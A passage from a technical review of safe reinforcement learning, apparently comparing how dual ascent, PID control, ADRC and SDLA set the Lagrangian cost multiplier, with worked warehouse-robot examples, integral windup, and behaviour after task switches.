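The scale of the cost may also have affected the learned multipliers. The team kept the limit at 25 for the arm because a tilt of 25 degrees seemed acceptable. But if the limit applies to the whole episode's cost, as it does in the HalfCheetah benchmark, it allows an average tilt of only 0.05 degrees, and a single step with the mug on its side would exceed it. Dual ascent would then keep raising λ as long as the arm knocked the mug over even occasionally.

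The PID version would react even more strongly, because part of its multiplier is proportional to the size of the violation. One episode with a fallen mug can exceed the limit by thousands, which would produce a very large penalty. This plausibly explains why the PID version had the lowest average cost in Safe Continual World and almost no success. Its negative forgetting score means little, because the agent had learned almost nothing that it could forget.

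### The missing record of λ

Coursey and colleagues do not report whether PPO-Lagrangian and the PID version carried λ over at each switch or reset it, though their public code should show this. They plot reward, cost and success during training but not λ, so the graphs alone cannot show whether λ was too low when violations rose.

The pilot took its CPO code from SafePO, so that library's defaults may indicate how the later study handled λ. According to SafePO's documentation, λ starts at 0.001 and changes once per epoch, a fixed block of training. The documentation describes no special handling of task changes. λ resets if an engineer creates a new multiplier for each task, and carries over if the robot changes within a single long run.

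For HalfCheetah, it may make little difference whether the multiplier λ is carried over or reset after a repair. Without the front leg, PPO-Lagrangian's total cost was only 77 per visit, about a twentieth of its cost on the intact robot. The damaged robot was probably far below its limit, so λ had a million steps to fall towards zero. By the time the leg came back, λ could have been almost as low as after a reset. The value from the last intact period would have been a better warm start if the agent still needed about the same multiplier.

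The way Coursey and colleagues tuned their methods may also have made dual lag worse. They chose PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier learning rates (0.025 to 0.034) by training only on the first task of each sequence, so the tuning did not test how fast λ adapted after a switch. They explain that tuning on the full sequence would have taken too much computing time, and that an engineer preparing a real robot would not know its future tasks.

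Recording λ is easy, since OmniSafe's version of PPO-Lagrangian logs it by default. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rerunning PPO-Lagrangian on the speed-limit tasks for Ant and Walker2d, a two-legged robot, with λ logged to compare how closely different methods follow the limit. Logging λ in Coursey and colleagues' experiments would help separate the two causes of violation. If cost jumped in the first episodes after a switch, before the policy had changed much, the old behaviour would be the cause. If cost rose later, while λ was still climbing, dual lag would be the more likely cause.

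### Later tests that isolate the multiplier

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, does track λ on new tasks. Its agent is a neural network that the researchers train in advance and then freeze. In a new task, the network adapts only by taking the history of its earlier actions, rewards and costs as input. A multiplier makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely:

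new probability ∝ old probability × e^(−λ × predicted cost).

The multiplier λ starts at zero in each new task, and dual ascent changes it in large steps after every episode. On the training tasks, the average λ peaked within three episodes in four of the five environments and around the tenth episode in the fifth, a grid world with hidden obstacles. The policy's weights stay fixed, so a new λ affects behaviour in the next episode, whereas a robot trained with PPO-Lagrangian would need retraining first.

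In this setup, switching on the multiplier reduced the share of episodes over budget in all five environments. The share fell from 20.1% to 16.4% for a simulated car avoiding hidden hazards, and from 21.0% to 18.4% for Ant. For Ant, however, the average excess per episode rose from 1.56 to 2.23, so violations became less frequent but larger.

The multiplier can't prevent violations in the first episode because it is still zero. In the HalfCheetah and Ant tasks, cost dropped sharply after that episode, but it also dropped sharply for a similar agent with no multiplier. Much of the early violation therefore seems to occur because the agent doesn't yet know the task, as it did for CPO with the button.

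The researchers also tested fixed multipliers, which they chose using the training tasks. The adaptive multiplier gave a lower average excess in four of the five environments. For Ant, a fixed value of 10 did better, with an excess of 1.78 instead of 2.23 and slightly fewer violations. However, the robot earned less reward. The adaptive and fixed multipliers also differed in average size, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of adapting.

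In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) tested carry-over more directly. Their agent crosses a two-dimensional grid to reach a goal and incurs a cost for each step in a forbidden area. It learns separately where its actions lead, what reward it gets there and what cost it incurs there. It combines these estimates only when it chooses an action, by maximising expected reward minus λ times expected cost. A change in λ therefore affects its choices immediately, whereas an ordinary agent that learned a single combined value would have to relearn that value.

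After training, the researchers changed the shape of the forbidden area and updated the agent in three stages. They first retrained its reward and cost estimates with the old multiplier, λ, then adjusted λ alone, and finally retrained the whole network. When the forbidden area changed from a diamond to a larger square, the agent adapted its route quickly in the first stage, before λ was adjusted. Adjusting λ afterwards had mixed effects. In this small environment, the agent mainly needed to learn where the costs were, and the old λ was good enough in the meantime.

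*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) describes LILAC+, a method that tightens its safety requirements when the agent seems unable to adapt as fast as the environment demands. In the paper's main comparison, fixed constraints reduced violations relative to an unconstrained agent but remained vulnerable to strong changes. LILAC+ reduced violations while preserving useful reward. Its tighter requirements can restrict the agent's actions before the policy has learned the new task, so they address early violations that a correct multiplier would not prevent.

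## PID control of the multiplier in Safety Gym

The PID version of PPO had a lower total cost than PPO-Lagrangian on all three of Coursey and colleagues' task-sequence benchmarks, although the robot arm it controlled almost never finished a task. Stooke and colleagues developed the PID method because dual ascent overshot the cost limit or oscillated around it in most of the environments they tried. They designed it for agents learning a single task, so its value after a task switch is partly inferred.

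### Dual ascent as integral control

PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control is a standard engineering method for keeping a measured quantity at a target. Cruise control, for example, measures the car's speed, compares it with the set speed and adjusts the throttle. Stooke and colleagues describe safe reinforcement learning in the same terms, with the cost as the measured quantity, the cost limit as the target and the multiplier λ as the quantity the controller adjusts.

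Dual ascent is a controller with only an integral part, because λ is a step size times the running sum of past excesses. That sum peaks when the cost falls back to the limit, so λ trailed the cost by a quarter of a cycle in the two-variable model. If the excess follows sin(ωt), its running sum follows −cos(ωt), which is the same wave a quarter of a cycle later.

### The PID update line by line

After each batch of episodes, the PID method computes four quantities:

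Δ = J_C − d

D = max(0, J_C − previous J_C)

I_new = max(0, I_old + Δ)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I_new + K_D D)

Δ is the current excess over the limit, D is the rise in cost since the last measurement, and I is the running sum of excesses. The engineer chooses the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives dual ascent again, with K_I as the step size.

Suppose the warehouse robot has settled at its limit of 25 bumps with λ = 4, and then exceeds the limit in one batch. The gains are K_P = 0.05, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1.

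| Bumps per shift | Δ | D | I | λ with PID | λ with dual ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 40 | 15 | 15 | 415 | 6.40 | 4.15 |
| 30 | 5 | 0 | 420 | 4.45 | 4.20 |
| 20 | −5 | 0 | 415 | 3.90 | 4.15 |

PID control raises the penalty λ by more than half in one update and lowers it below 4 once the robot is under the limit. Dual ascent barely changes λ, which is still above 4 when the robot has become too cautious.

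The derivative term is one-sided, so it raises λ when the cost rises but doesn't lower λ when the cost falls. With a two-sided derivative, the penalty would weaken while the cost was still falling toward the limit. The derivative is computed from the cost rather than from its excess over the limit, so if the owner cuts the limit from 25 to 4, the proportional term reacts at once, but the derivative term doesn't react until the robot's behaviour changes.

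The method starts with a previous cost of zero, which can matter at a task switch. If an engineer creates a new controller for a robot that already averages 25 bumps, the controller counts all 25 as an increase, which adds 2.5 to λ in this example. Stooke and colleagues started every agent from random weights, so their tests don't cover this case.

Without the floor on I, a robot that spent months under its limit would build up a very negative I. After a task switch, it could violate the limit for a long time before any penalty returned.

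The controller reacts more slowly than these formulas suggest because Stooke and colleagues smoothed the noisy cost measurements. Each new measurement of the excess cost made up 5% of the smoothed value used in the proportional term, so that term took about 14 updates to reflect half of a sudden jump. Each update used 13,312 steps of experience, so 14 updates took nearly 190 full episodes. The derivative term compared the smoothed cost with its value 15 updates earlier.

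They also rescaled the objective that the policy maximises:

(J − λJ_C)/(1 + λ) = (1 − u)J − uJ_C, where u = λ/(1 + λ).

Dividing by 1 + λ leaves the best policy for a given λ unchanged, but it prevents a large λ from causing huge policy updates that destabilise learning. The weights on reward and cost add up to 1. At λ = 4 they are 0.2 and 0.8. At λ = 99 they are 0.01 and 0.99, so the agent almost stops learning from reward. Stooke and colleagues applied the same rescaling to their dual-ascent baseline. They also trained separate estimates of future reward and future cost, as Girstl and colleagues later did.

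### The Safety Gym tests

Safety Gym is a set of simulated navigation tasks from OpenAI. A robot earns reward for moving towards a goal and a larger reward for reaching it, after which a new goal appears. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps. Hazards are scattered across the floor, often in the robot's path, and touching one incurs a cost without necessarily slowing the robot down. The robots range from Point, the simplest, to Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints.

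Stooke and colleagues ran their main comparison on four tasks, with cost limits of 25 for the Point goal task, 50 for the Car button task and a harder Doggo goal task, and 200 for the Doggo button task. They varied K_I over several powers of ten and combined each value with a K_P of 0, 0.25 or 1, averaging four runs per setting. They judged each setting by its final reward and its total cost above the limit.

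Without a proportional term, raising K_I on the Doggo goal task made the cost oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but it also lowered the final reward. Adding the proportional term damped most oscillations to the noise level for any K_I above 0.0001, and reward stayed fairly high for any K_I below 0.1. This left a usable range for K_I spanning a factor of about a thousand. On all four tasks, the proportional term lowered the total over-limit cost as long as K_I was below 0.1.

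To find out why a high integral gain lowers reward, Stooke and colleagues recorded the weight u during the first 500 updates of Doggo's button task. With K_I = 0.1 and no proportional term, u swung between values near 1, where the agent learns almost nothing about reward, and values near 0, where it ignores the hazards. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, u stayed relatively steady and the agent could learn from reward at every update.

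In the two-variable model, a larger step size lowers the minimum violation needed to raise λ. The proportional and derivative terms cannot change this minimum. Increasing the step size is a limited remedy in Safety Gym, where it eventually reduces reward because cost measurements are noisy and a fast multiplier follows the noise.

The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on Doggo's button task, with or without a proportional term. It also made the cost rise more slowly towards the limit, which would give people monitoring a learning robot more time to step in.

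None of these 2020 experiments switches an agent to a new reward or new dynamics. The goals and hazards move, but in the same way throughout training, so the agent is always learning one task. The closest test was a pair of supplementary runs in which Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit partway through, from 10 to 35 for Point and from 50 to 100 for the car. The derivative term made the cost rise more gradually and overshoot less. However, raising the limit is less risky than lowering it, because a looser limit normally calls for a lower λ, and the old λ keeps the agent more cautious than necessary. The experiments don't include the dangerous case, in which a trained agent suddenly needs a higher λ.

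### When the reward changes scale

Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the optimal multiplier λ* ten times as large. The controller's gains must also grow tenfold, or it will behave as though they had all been divided by ten. Stooke and colleagues confirmed this in Point's goal task, where learning with K_I = 0.1 and rewards multiplied by ten looked the same as learning with K_I = 0.01 and ordinary rewards.

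A switch that changes the reward scale therefore makes both λ and the gains wrong. In the two-variable model, multiplying task A's reward by ten raises λ* from 0.7 to 7. Raising λ that far takes at least 63 units of over-limit cost with a step size of 0.1, but only 6.3 with a step size of 1. The proportional term also loses most of its effect. A gain of 9 multiplied the friction by ten in the original task but less than doubles it in the rescaled one.

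To correct for scale, Stooke and colleagues multiply the cost part of the policy update by the ratio of the two gradients:

β = ‖∇J‖ / ‖∇J_C‖

The numerator is the size of the reward's gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and the denominator is the size of the cost's gradient. With this correction, the penalty per unit of cost is λβ, so at λ = 1 the reward and the penalty have gradients of equal size, whatever units reward and cost are measured in. λ should settle at 1, because the two gradients cancel at the best policy that just meets its cost limit.

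They tested the correction on Point's goal task with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, using K_I = 0.001 and K_P = 0.1. The cost and reward curves differed greatly between the three runs without the correction, but were nearly identical with it. Each run kept one reward scale throughout, so the test shows that one set of gains can serve several tasks, but not how the correction behaves when the scale changes during training.

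The warehouse robot suggests that this depends on the kind of switch. Before the switch, the robot has λ = 1 and β = 4, so it pays 4 per bump. If deliveries suddenly earn double, the reward gradient doubles, β rises to 8, and the robot faces the right penalty without any change in λ. (Smoothing delays this a little, since Stooke and colleagues averaged β over recent updates.)

On the slippery floor, which quadruples the bumps from every way of driving, the correction makes the robot less safe. The cost gradient also quadruples, so β falls from 4 to 1, and the penalty per bump falls with it, even though the robot now causes 100 bumps per shift. The reward gradient and the weighted cost gradient are still equal in size, so the robot does not slow down until λ rises. Without the correction, the old penalty of 4 would have made it slow down immediately. The correction balances the two gradients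 at the agent's current behaviour, even if that behaviour is far over the limit.

For the same reason, the correction removes the friction from the two-variable model. When the robot drives faster, the slope of its reward falls, but β falls with it, so the robot meets no extra resistance. The oscillations under plain dual ascent would then not die out, and only the proportional term would provide damping.

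The correction also doesn't make λ* the same for every task. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured λ* on four navigation tasks without the correction and suggested testing whether it would make the values more consistent. They tested this in the revised version, which covers the eight tasks and 25 fixed multipliers described earlier, and λ* still ranged from 0.73 to 4.33 at a cost limit of 25. One likely reason is that noise in the measured gradients affects their sizes and therefore β. A warm start at λ = 1 would be reasonable for some of these tasks, but it would be less than a quarter of the highest λ*.

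### Integral windup

When a violation lasts a long time, the running sum causes a different problem, which control engineers call integral windup. Suppose the warehouse robot damages a wheel and can't get below 50 bumps per shift, but its limit is still 25. With K_I = 0.01, the integral part of λ grows by 0.25 at every update. After 1,000 updates it has risen from 4 to 254, although no penalty could have brought the robot under its limit.

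Someone then repairs the wheel, and λ = 4 would be right again. But λ is still above 250, so the robot does best by hardly moving. Even with no bumps, λ falls by only 0.25 per update and takes another 1,000 updates to return to 4. A smaller K_I would not shorten this period, because λ would climb less but also fall more slowly.

Windup is worst under tight limits. A cost can exceed its limit by any amount, but because it cannot be negative, it can fall below the limit by at most the limit itself. Undoing a violation therefore takes at least as many updates as the stored excess divided by the limit. With a limit of 4 bumps, 1,000 updates at 50 bumps would take at least 11,500 updates to undo. With a limit of zero, λ would never come down. In Coursey and colleagues' coffee-mug benchmark, where the limit was 25, a single measured cost of 45,000 would take about 1,800 cost-free updates to remove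 from the sum.

Plain dual ascent has the same weakness. The proportional and derivative terms respond only to recent costs, so they don't cause windup, but they don't eliminate it either.

#### Letting the sum leak

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, noticed the problem within a single task. When the limit was very tight and the untrained policy unsafe, the integral grew rapidly. They replaced the running sum with a weighted average:

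I_new = I_old + w(Δ − I_old), with w between 0 and 1.

Each update discards a fraction w of the integral term's old value, so recent violations count most. In the damaged-wheel example, the integral term I would settle at 25 instead of growing by 25,000, and it would fade soon after the repair.

The drawback is that a leaky integral also loses the useful part of λ. If the cost stays exactly at the limit, I decays to zero and the penalty disappears. The agent therefore settles somewhat above its limit, where a constant violation keeps I above zero. In the two-variable model, the lasting excess is λ*/(1 + K_P + K_I). In task B, where λ* is 1.7, gains totaling 19 leave the robot permanently 0.085 over its limit of 0.3, and the total over-limit cost grows for as long as training continues.

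Zhang and colleagues reported that their agent had fewer violations during training than the comparison methods on two Safety Gym tasks. The agent also had other protections, such as sampling several actions and taking the one with the lowest predicted cost, so the comparison doesn't show how much the leak contributed. The equation above is the one to implement, because the printed algorithm adds only the positive part of w(Δ − I), which would let the stored value rise but never fall.

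#### Capping or normalising the multiplier

A cap is simpler, but its effect depends on which number it limits. The PID code in OmniSafe has a setting for the maximum penalty. In its basic mode, this setting limits the λ that the policy receives but not the stored integral, so it makes the penalty less extreme without stopping the windup. If the cap is 100 and the integral has reached 254, λ stays at 100 until the integral has fallen by 154.

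Capping the integral itself limits how far λ has to fall once the agent stops violating the constraint. With a cap of 10, the repaired warehouse robot could be back at λ = 4 after 24 updates without bumps. The engineer has to set the cap above the highest λ* that any future task will need, because a lower cap would leave the agent permanently over its limit. Spoor and colleagues used a maximum penalty of 100 in their PID runs, more than twenty times the highest λ* they later measured at a cost limit of 25.

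Rescaling by 1 + λ doesn't prevent windup either, because it limits the size of policy updates but not the stored sum. At λ = 99, the cost has 99% of the weight. Raising λ to 999 increases that to 99.9%, which makes little difference to the policy but means λ must later fall by an additional 900.

The alternative is to control the normalised weight u directly and keep it between 0 and 1. Stooke and colleagues left experiments with this to future work. OmniSafe includes a mode that limits both the stored integral and the final output to that range. Even after a long violation, u then starts to fall as soon as the cost drops below the limit. Using u also narrows the differences between tasks, because multipliers of 0.73 and 4.33 correspond to weights of 0.42 and 0.81. But at u = 1 reward has no effect on training, so a policy kept there may lose its ability to do the task.

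OmniSafe makes a warm start easier than FSRL does. It stores the integral already multiplied by K_I and initializes that product to the chosen multiplier, so an engineer can enter the desired starting value, such as 1.7, directly.

### Later tests of PID

Other researchers have had less success with PID than its inventors had. *Saute RL* (2022), a paper on a method for keeping almost every episode within its safety budget, compares PID with ordinary dual ascent and reports no significant difference between them, even after considerable tuning. In a task where a car drives to a goal, both earned an average reward of 2.91. The average cost was 13.72 with PID and 16.65 with dual ascent, but the costliest 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID and at least 64 with dual ascent. Neither method converged on another task, which used a simulated reaching arm.

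Spoor and colleagues compared the two methods on four tasks with a limit of 25 and averaged the results over six runs. They set the derivative gain to zero and the other two gains to 0.0001. The table gives the best reward reached within the limit and the share of training time spent over the limit after the agent first met it.

| Task | Best reward, dual ascent | Time over limit, dual ascent | Best reward, PID | Time over limit, PID |
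|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | limit never met | limit never met |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

λ moved more steadily with PID on every task, but this led to fewer violations only on Circle and Push. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID needs careful tuning and that engineers can't simply switch it on.

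A more specific explanation is that the gains were very small. If the cost is 30 over the limit, a proportional gain of 0.0001 adds only 0.003 to λ. The integral part also grows by 0.003 per update, so raising λ by 1 takes about 330 updates, or nearly 7 million steps of experience. Dual ascent, with a learning rate of 0.035, was between 12 and 350 times as fast, depending on the optimiser. The PID runs were therefore close to a test of very slow dual ascent. That would explain both the steady λ and the failure on Goal, where the researchers searched for the best fixed multiplier at values up to 7.5. On Circle, they searched only up to 2, so a slow controller didn't need to raise λ as much.

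In the same study, agents with a learned multiplier earned more reward on Button and Push than agents trained from the beginning at a fixed λ*. The learned multiplier started near zero, so agents first pursued reward and then corrected their violations, while the fixed penalty made agents cautious throughout. Warm-starting the multiplier at λ* for an untrained agent may therefore prevent violations but lower final reward. Spoor and colleagues suggest letting the agent violate the limit in training and deploying the best version that meets it, which makes sense only where violations do no real damage.

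According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, λ oscillates if the proportional gain is too large and adjusts slowly if it is too small. In the two-variable model, a larger proportional gain only adds damping, but that model has no measurement noise. In a real agent, the proportional term multiplies every error in the measured cost and passes it directly to λ. The derivative term is even more sensitive to noise, because the difference between two noisy measurements can be mostly noise. Some methods for agents that move from offline to online training adjust the gains as training proceeds.

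### Several limits at once

In *LOCU*, Lim and Yoo (2026) tested PID on a harder problem with three limits, each with its own multiplier. A simulated ball earned reward for circling a point and incurred separate costs for leaving a marked area, moving too fast and moving too slowly. Lim and Yoo trained five agents for each of the 30 combinations of two K_P values, five K_I values and three K_D values. Only a narrow range of settings, around K_I = 0.001, kept the costs fairly steady near their limits. Stooke and colleagues had found that a far wider range worked with a single limit.

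The result doesn't rule out that other settings work, because each published curve averages all the runs that share one gain. The curve for K_I = 0.01, for example, averages 30 runs with different values of K_P and K_D, so poor runs could hide one good combination.

Having several limits is still likely to cause trouble. An untrained ball is usually too slow, so it violates the minimum speed from the start, and the multiplier for that limit can wind up before the ball has learned to circle. The penalties for driving too fast and too slowly also pull the policy in opposite directions. If both multipliers are high, their effects partly cancel while both sums keep growing. Lim and Yoo used gradient shaping to reduce such conflicts, but the results still depended heavily on the gains.

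A task switch would add to this difficulty because the optimal multipliers for the three limits may not change in the same way. If the new task rewards high speed more, it could require a higher penalty for driving too fast and a lower one for driving too slowly. The two controllers would then have to adjust their multipliers in opposite directions at the same time, and each adjustment would disturb the cost that the other controller measures.

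The PID formula is also worth checking before implementation, because published versions differ. Stooke and colleagues calculate λ afresh from the proportional, integral and derivative terms at each update, whereas the rule printed by Lim and Yoo adds those terms to the previous λ. OmniSafe's documentation also gives the additive rule, although its code calculates λ afresh. Adding the terms to the old λ turns the proportional term into an integral and the integral into a sum of sums. In the two-variable model without a derivative term, the bursts would then grow instead of dying out unless K_I were smaller than η times K_P, which is 0.001 when η = 0.001 and K_P = 1. This probably did not affect Lim and Yoo's results, because their PID code builds on FSRL, which recalculates λ at each update.

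## Estimating the disturbance or recomputing the multiplier from current data

Dual ascent and PID control both keep a running sum of past violations, and after a task switch that sum still reflects the old task. Two newer methods are designed to set λ from more recent data. One estimates what is currently raising the cost and counteracts it. The other discards the old λ after every batch of episodes and solves for a new one.

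### Active disturbance rejection control

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) lumps everything a controller doesn't know about a system into a single disturbance, estimates it from measurements, and cancels it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, apply it to the multiplier. (They are a different team from the one that proposed the leaky integral.) They start from a crude model of training, in which the penalty slows the growth of the cost:

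J_C″ = f − λ

J_C″ is the cost's acceleration, and f is the disturbance, which includes the pull of the reward towards costly behaviour, changes in the policy, noise, and any change in the task. This equation is the version in the paper's appendix; the main text has a plus sign, which would make the penalty raise the cost. When the cost is steady, J_C″ is zero and f equals λ. In this model, estimating f therefore amounts to estimating λ*, the multiplier that the task needs.

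The controller takes three steps at each update. It first sets a temporary target r, which starts at the agent's current cost and glides down to the limit d. If the warehouse robot starts training at 100 bumps per shift with a limit of 25 and a glide rate of 0.1, the target is about 80 bumps after 10 updates, 55 after 20 and 32 after 40.

Next, an observer updates its estimate f̂ of the disturbance. The observer is a small formula that takes in the cost's rate of change and the current λ, and its effect is

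f̂′ = ω(f − f̂).

The estimate closes a fixed fraction of its error at each update, and the observer gain ω sets that fraction. The controller then computes the multiplier from the estimate and from the gap e = J_C − r between cost and target:

λ = f̂ + k₁e + k₂e′ − r″

If the estimate is exact, the gap obeys e″ + k₂e′ + k₁e = 0. This equation again describes a weight on a spring, but now the engineer chooses the stiffness k₁ and the friction k₂.

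Substituting the observer's formula for f̂ gives a more familiar rule:

λ = (k₁ + ωk₂)e + ωk₁∫e + (k₂ + ω)e′ − r″

Apart from the last term, this is PID control applied to the gap from the moving target instead of to the violation. Fixing r at the limit and holding ω constant gives ordinary PID. Dual ascent also requires the proportional and derivative gains to be zero, so k₂ = −ω and k₁ = ω². This makes the friction negative, but the paper's stability results assume positive friction, so they don't cover dual ascent even though it is algebraically a special case. The paper's baseline PID gains also correspond to a negative k₂, about −0.08.

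ADRC extends PID with the gliding target and an automatic choice of ω. It calculates a lower bound on ω from how sharply the cost has been changing, which reduces the tuning needed. Implementations should follow the equation above, because the printed pseudocode uses k₁ + ω as the derivative gain instead of k₂ + ω.

### What the headline reductions compare

Zhang and colleagues tested three simulated robots (Car, Racecar and Ant) on four Safety Gym-style tasks with a cost limit of 25. They combined ADRC, PID and dual ascent with four learning algorithms: PPO, the related TRPO, and two that reuse stored experience, DDPG and TD3. In the abstract, they report reductions of up to 74% in violations, 89% in their magnitude and 67% in average cost. All three figures compare ADRC with PID in one test, where Racecar is trained with PPO to reach a goal and k₁ is 0.01. Gains on the same task are smaller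 in the main comparison, which averages five seeds and uses k₁ = 0.1.

| Racecar goal task, PPO | Episodes over the limit | Magnitude of violation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain test: dual ascent | 84.35% | 30.16 | 53.38 |
| Gain test: PID | 79.25% | 23.88 | 46.44 |
| Gain test: ADRC, k₁ = 0.01 | 20.43% | 2.50 | 15.42 |
| Five seeds: dual ascent | 80.87% | 31.18 | 54.24 |
| Five seeds: PID | 72.30% | 27.11 | 49.02 |
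| Five seeds: ADRC, k₁ = 0.1 | 47.08% | 12.31 | 30.12 |

Over five seeds, the reductions relative to PID are 35%, 55% and 39%. The headline row is in some doubt because an appendix table lists the same three numbers under TRPO and a box-pushing task. Other tables suggest that the numbers are misplaced in the appendix.

The paper defines magnitude as the excess cost averaged over the episodes that broke the limit, but its numbers fit only an average over all episodes. An average over all episodes is proportional to the total over-limit cost, which makes it a good measure here.

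ADRC's benefit varies a lot with the learning algorithm. With DDPG on the Car button task, 99.49% of episodes exceeded the limit under ADRC and 98.87% under PID. On a speed-limit task for the one-legged Hopper, ADRC cut TRPO's violation rate from 39.33% to 0.93%, but average reward during training also fell, from 1,448 to 1,081.

### ADRC after a task switch

None of these experiments changes the task during training. The closest is a test with artificial noise on a swimming robot. Under ADRC, the violation rate rose from 11.30% without noise to 23.95% at the highest noise level, and reward fell by about two thirds. The violation rate was still below the 35.43% for PID without added noise. Noise that is present throughout differs from a sudden, lasting change, so what follows is inference from the equations.

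The rule still contains ∫e, so the old task's violations still count in full. As with PID, only the integral can keep λ raised once the cost is back at the limit, so the observer, like dual ascent, adjusts to the new task through violations. Raising λ permanently by 1 takes a net violation of 1/(ωk₁). With k₁ = 0.1 and ω = 1, the warehouse robot has to accumulate 40 bumps over its limit before λ can settle at 8 instead of 4.

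A larger ω speeds this up. In the two-variable model with the default k₁ and k₂, switching from task A to task B gives a total over-limit cost of about 62 when ω = 1 and 17 when ω = 10. Dual ascent with the same integral gains gives 69 and 21. Most of the improvement comes from the higher integral gain, which dual ascent could also use. Noisy cost measurements limit how high either method can set that gain.

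At a rate of 0.1, the gliding target practically reaches the limit within 100 updates, usually long before a task switch. From then on, the method is PID with automatically chosen gains. This matters because the target accounts for much of the method's benefit in some tests. With TRPO on the Car button task, 26.35% of episodes exceeded the limit under full ADRC, compared with 74.95% without the gliding target and 85.15% under PID.

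Restarting the target at each switch would help only in some cases. If deliveries start to earn double, the robot is still at 25 bumps at the switch, so the target would start at the limit and stay there. On the slippery floor, the target would start at 100. The controller would then allow the jump by design, and even a robot that followed the target perfectly would accumulate 1,500 bumps over its limit.

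The automatic gain could also cause problems. Its formula uses the largest change in the cost's acceleration, relative to the change in cost, during training, so one abrupt task switch could keep ω high from then on. The pseudocode stores the plain sum of past gaps and multiplies it by ωk₁ at every update. If ω doubles, the accumulated part of λ therefore doubles immediately, even without a new violation. For the warehouse robot, that would mean a jump from 4 to 8, which is correct if deliveries earn double but four times too high on the slippery floor.

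### Solving for λ from one batch

The method in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (SDLA) removes the running sum. After each batch of episodes, it holds the data fixed and searches for the λ that suits them best.

The obvious way to do this fails. For a fixed policy with average cost c, the part of the Lagrangian that depends on λ is λ(d − c), a straight line. Its minimum is at λ = 0 if the cost is under the limit and at the highest allowed λ if the cost is over it, so the penalty would switch fully on and off. SDLA instead minimises

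τ log[average of e^((Rᵢ − λCᵢ)/τ)] + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β),

where Rᵢ and Cᵢ are the reward and cost of episode i, and λ must lie between 0 and 10 in the experiments. Setting the slope to zero gives the solution, as long as it falls inside that range:

λ = β(c + m − d)

Here c is the plain average cost of the batch and m is a weighted average. An episode's weight is proportional to e^((Rᵢ − λCᵢ)/τ), so episodes that score highest once the penalty λCᵢ is subtracted count most. A search that repeatedly discards a third of the remaining range finds λ to within about 0.02 in 15 rounds.

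The last term in the objective, λ²/(2β), is a regularising term that discourages large multipliers, so the multiplier rises gradually instead of switching on and off. If every episode has the same cost, m equals c and the rule becomes λ = β(2c − d). The penalty then starts when the cost reaches half the limit and grows by 2β for each extra unit of cost. A small β makes this increase gentle, and an infinite β removes the regularising term.

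With PPO, SDLA kept the average final cost under the limit of 25 on all five speed-limit tasks tested. On four of the five, it also earned the most reward of the PPO-based methods that met the limit. During training, 6.7% of logged updates exceeded the limit on Ant, compared with 38.7% under dual ascent. On Walker2d, 13.0% did, compared with 41.7%. SDLA's multiplier moved about ten times as much per update as dual ascent's, so a steady λ is a poor sign of safety, as Spoor and colleagues' PID runs also suggested.

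With SAC, an algorithm that reuses stored experience, SDLA again stayed under the limit on all five tasks. Dual ascent with SAC exceeded it on three, including HalfCheetah, where its average cost was 43.65, compared with 15.06 for SDLA. On HASARD, a set of tasks in which the agent sees only first-person images, PPO with SDLA was the only tested method to meet the average cost limit in all 18 settings. The HASARD baseline results came from archived runs, usually three per setting.

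### How a recomputed multiplier handles a switch

SDLA's experiments don't change the task during training either. Its formulas nevertheless make clear predictions.

λ lags the data by only one update, because the policy learns from each new batch using the λ computed from the previous batch, and SDLA then solves for a new λ. The paper notes that solving before the policy update would remove this delay. SDLA keeps no running sum of violations that could wind up, and λ can rise without the violation first reaching a minimum size.

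The new λ can still be wrong, because the right β depends on the task. When every episode has the same cost, λ at the limit is βd. The policy settles exactly at the limit only if βd equals λ*, so the warehouse robot needs β = 4/25 = 0.16. The paper proves a general version of this condition. The table applies it to the earlier task changes, after full training and with λ capped at 10.

| Change to the task | Limit | β needed | Bumps with β = 0.16 | Bumps with β = 2 |
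|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0.16 | 25 | 13.8 |
| Deliveries earn twice the reward | 25 | 0.32 | 34 | 16 |
| Slippery floor | 25 | 0.08 | 19.6 | 13.2 |
| Owner cuts the limit | 4 | 2.5 | 17.1 | 4.4 |

With β tuned to the original task, doubling the reward leaves the robot permanently 9 bumps over its limit, and cutting the limit leaves it 13 over. Dual ascent would eventually bring the robot down to the limit in both cases. SDLA replaces a temporary violation with a smaller but lasting one, which may add up to more total violation if the task continues for long.

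A large β makes the result much less dependent on the task, but it holds the cost near half the limit and reduces reward. The paper's tests on Ant provide some evidence for this. The final cost was 19.73 at β = 0.1 and between 10.5 and 15.3 at five larger values, close to half the limit of 25. This reduced Ant's reward by less than 4%, whereas the warehouse robot with β = 2 would lose about a quarter of its reward. Large values also make λ fluctuate more, and the paper's convergence proof, which covers small problems without neural networks, requires β to be small enough.

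On the slippery floor, the first batch averages 100 bumps, so SDLA with β = 0.16 immediately raises λ from 4 to the cap of 10, although the new task needs only 2. This overreaction is brief because λ depends on the current cost and returns to 4 as soon as the robot is back to 25 bumps.

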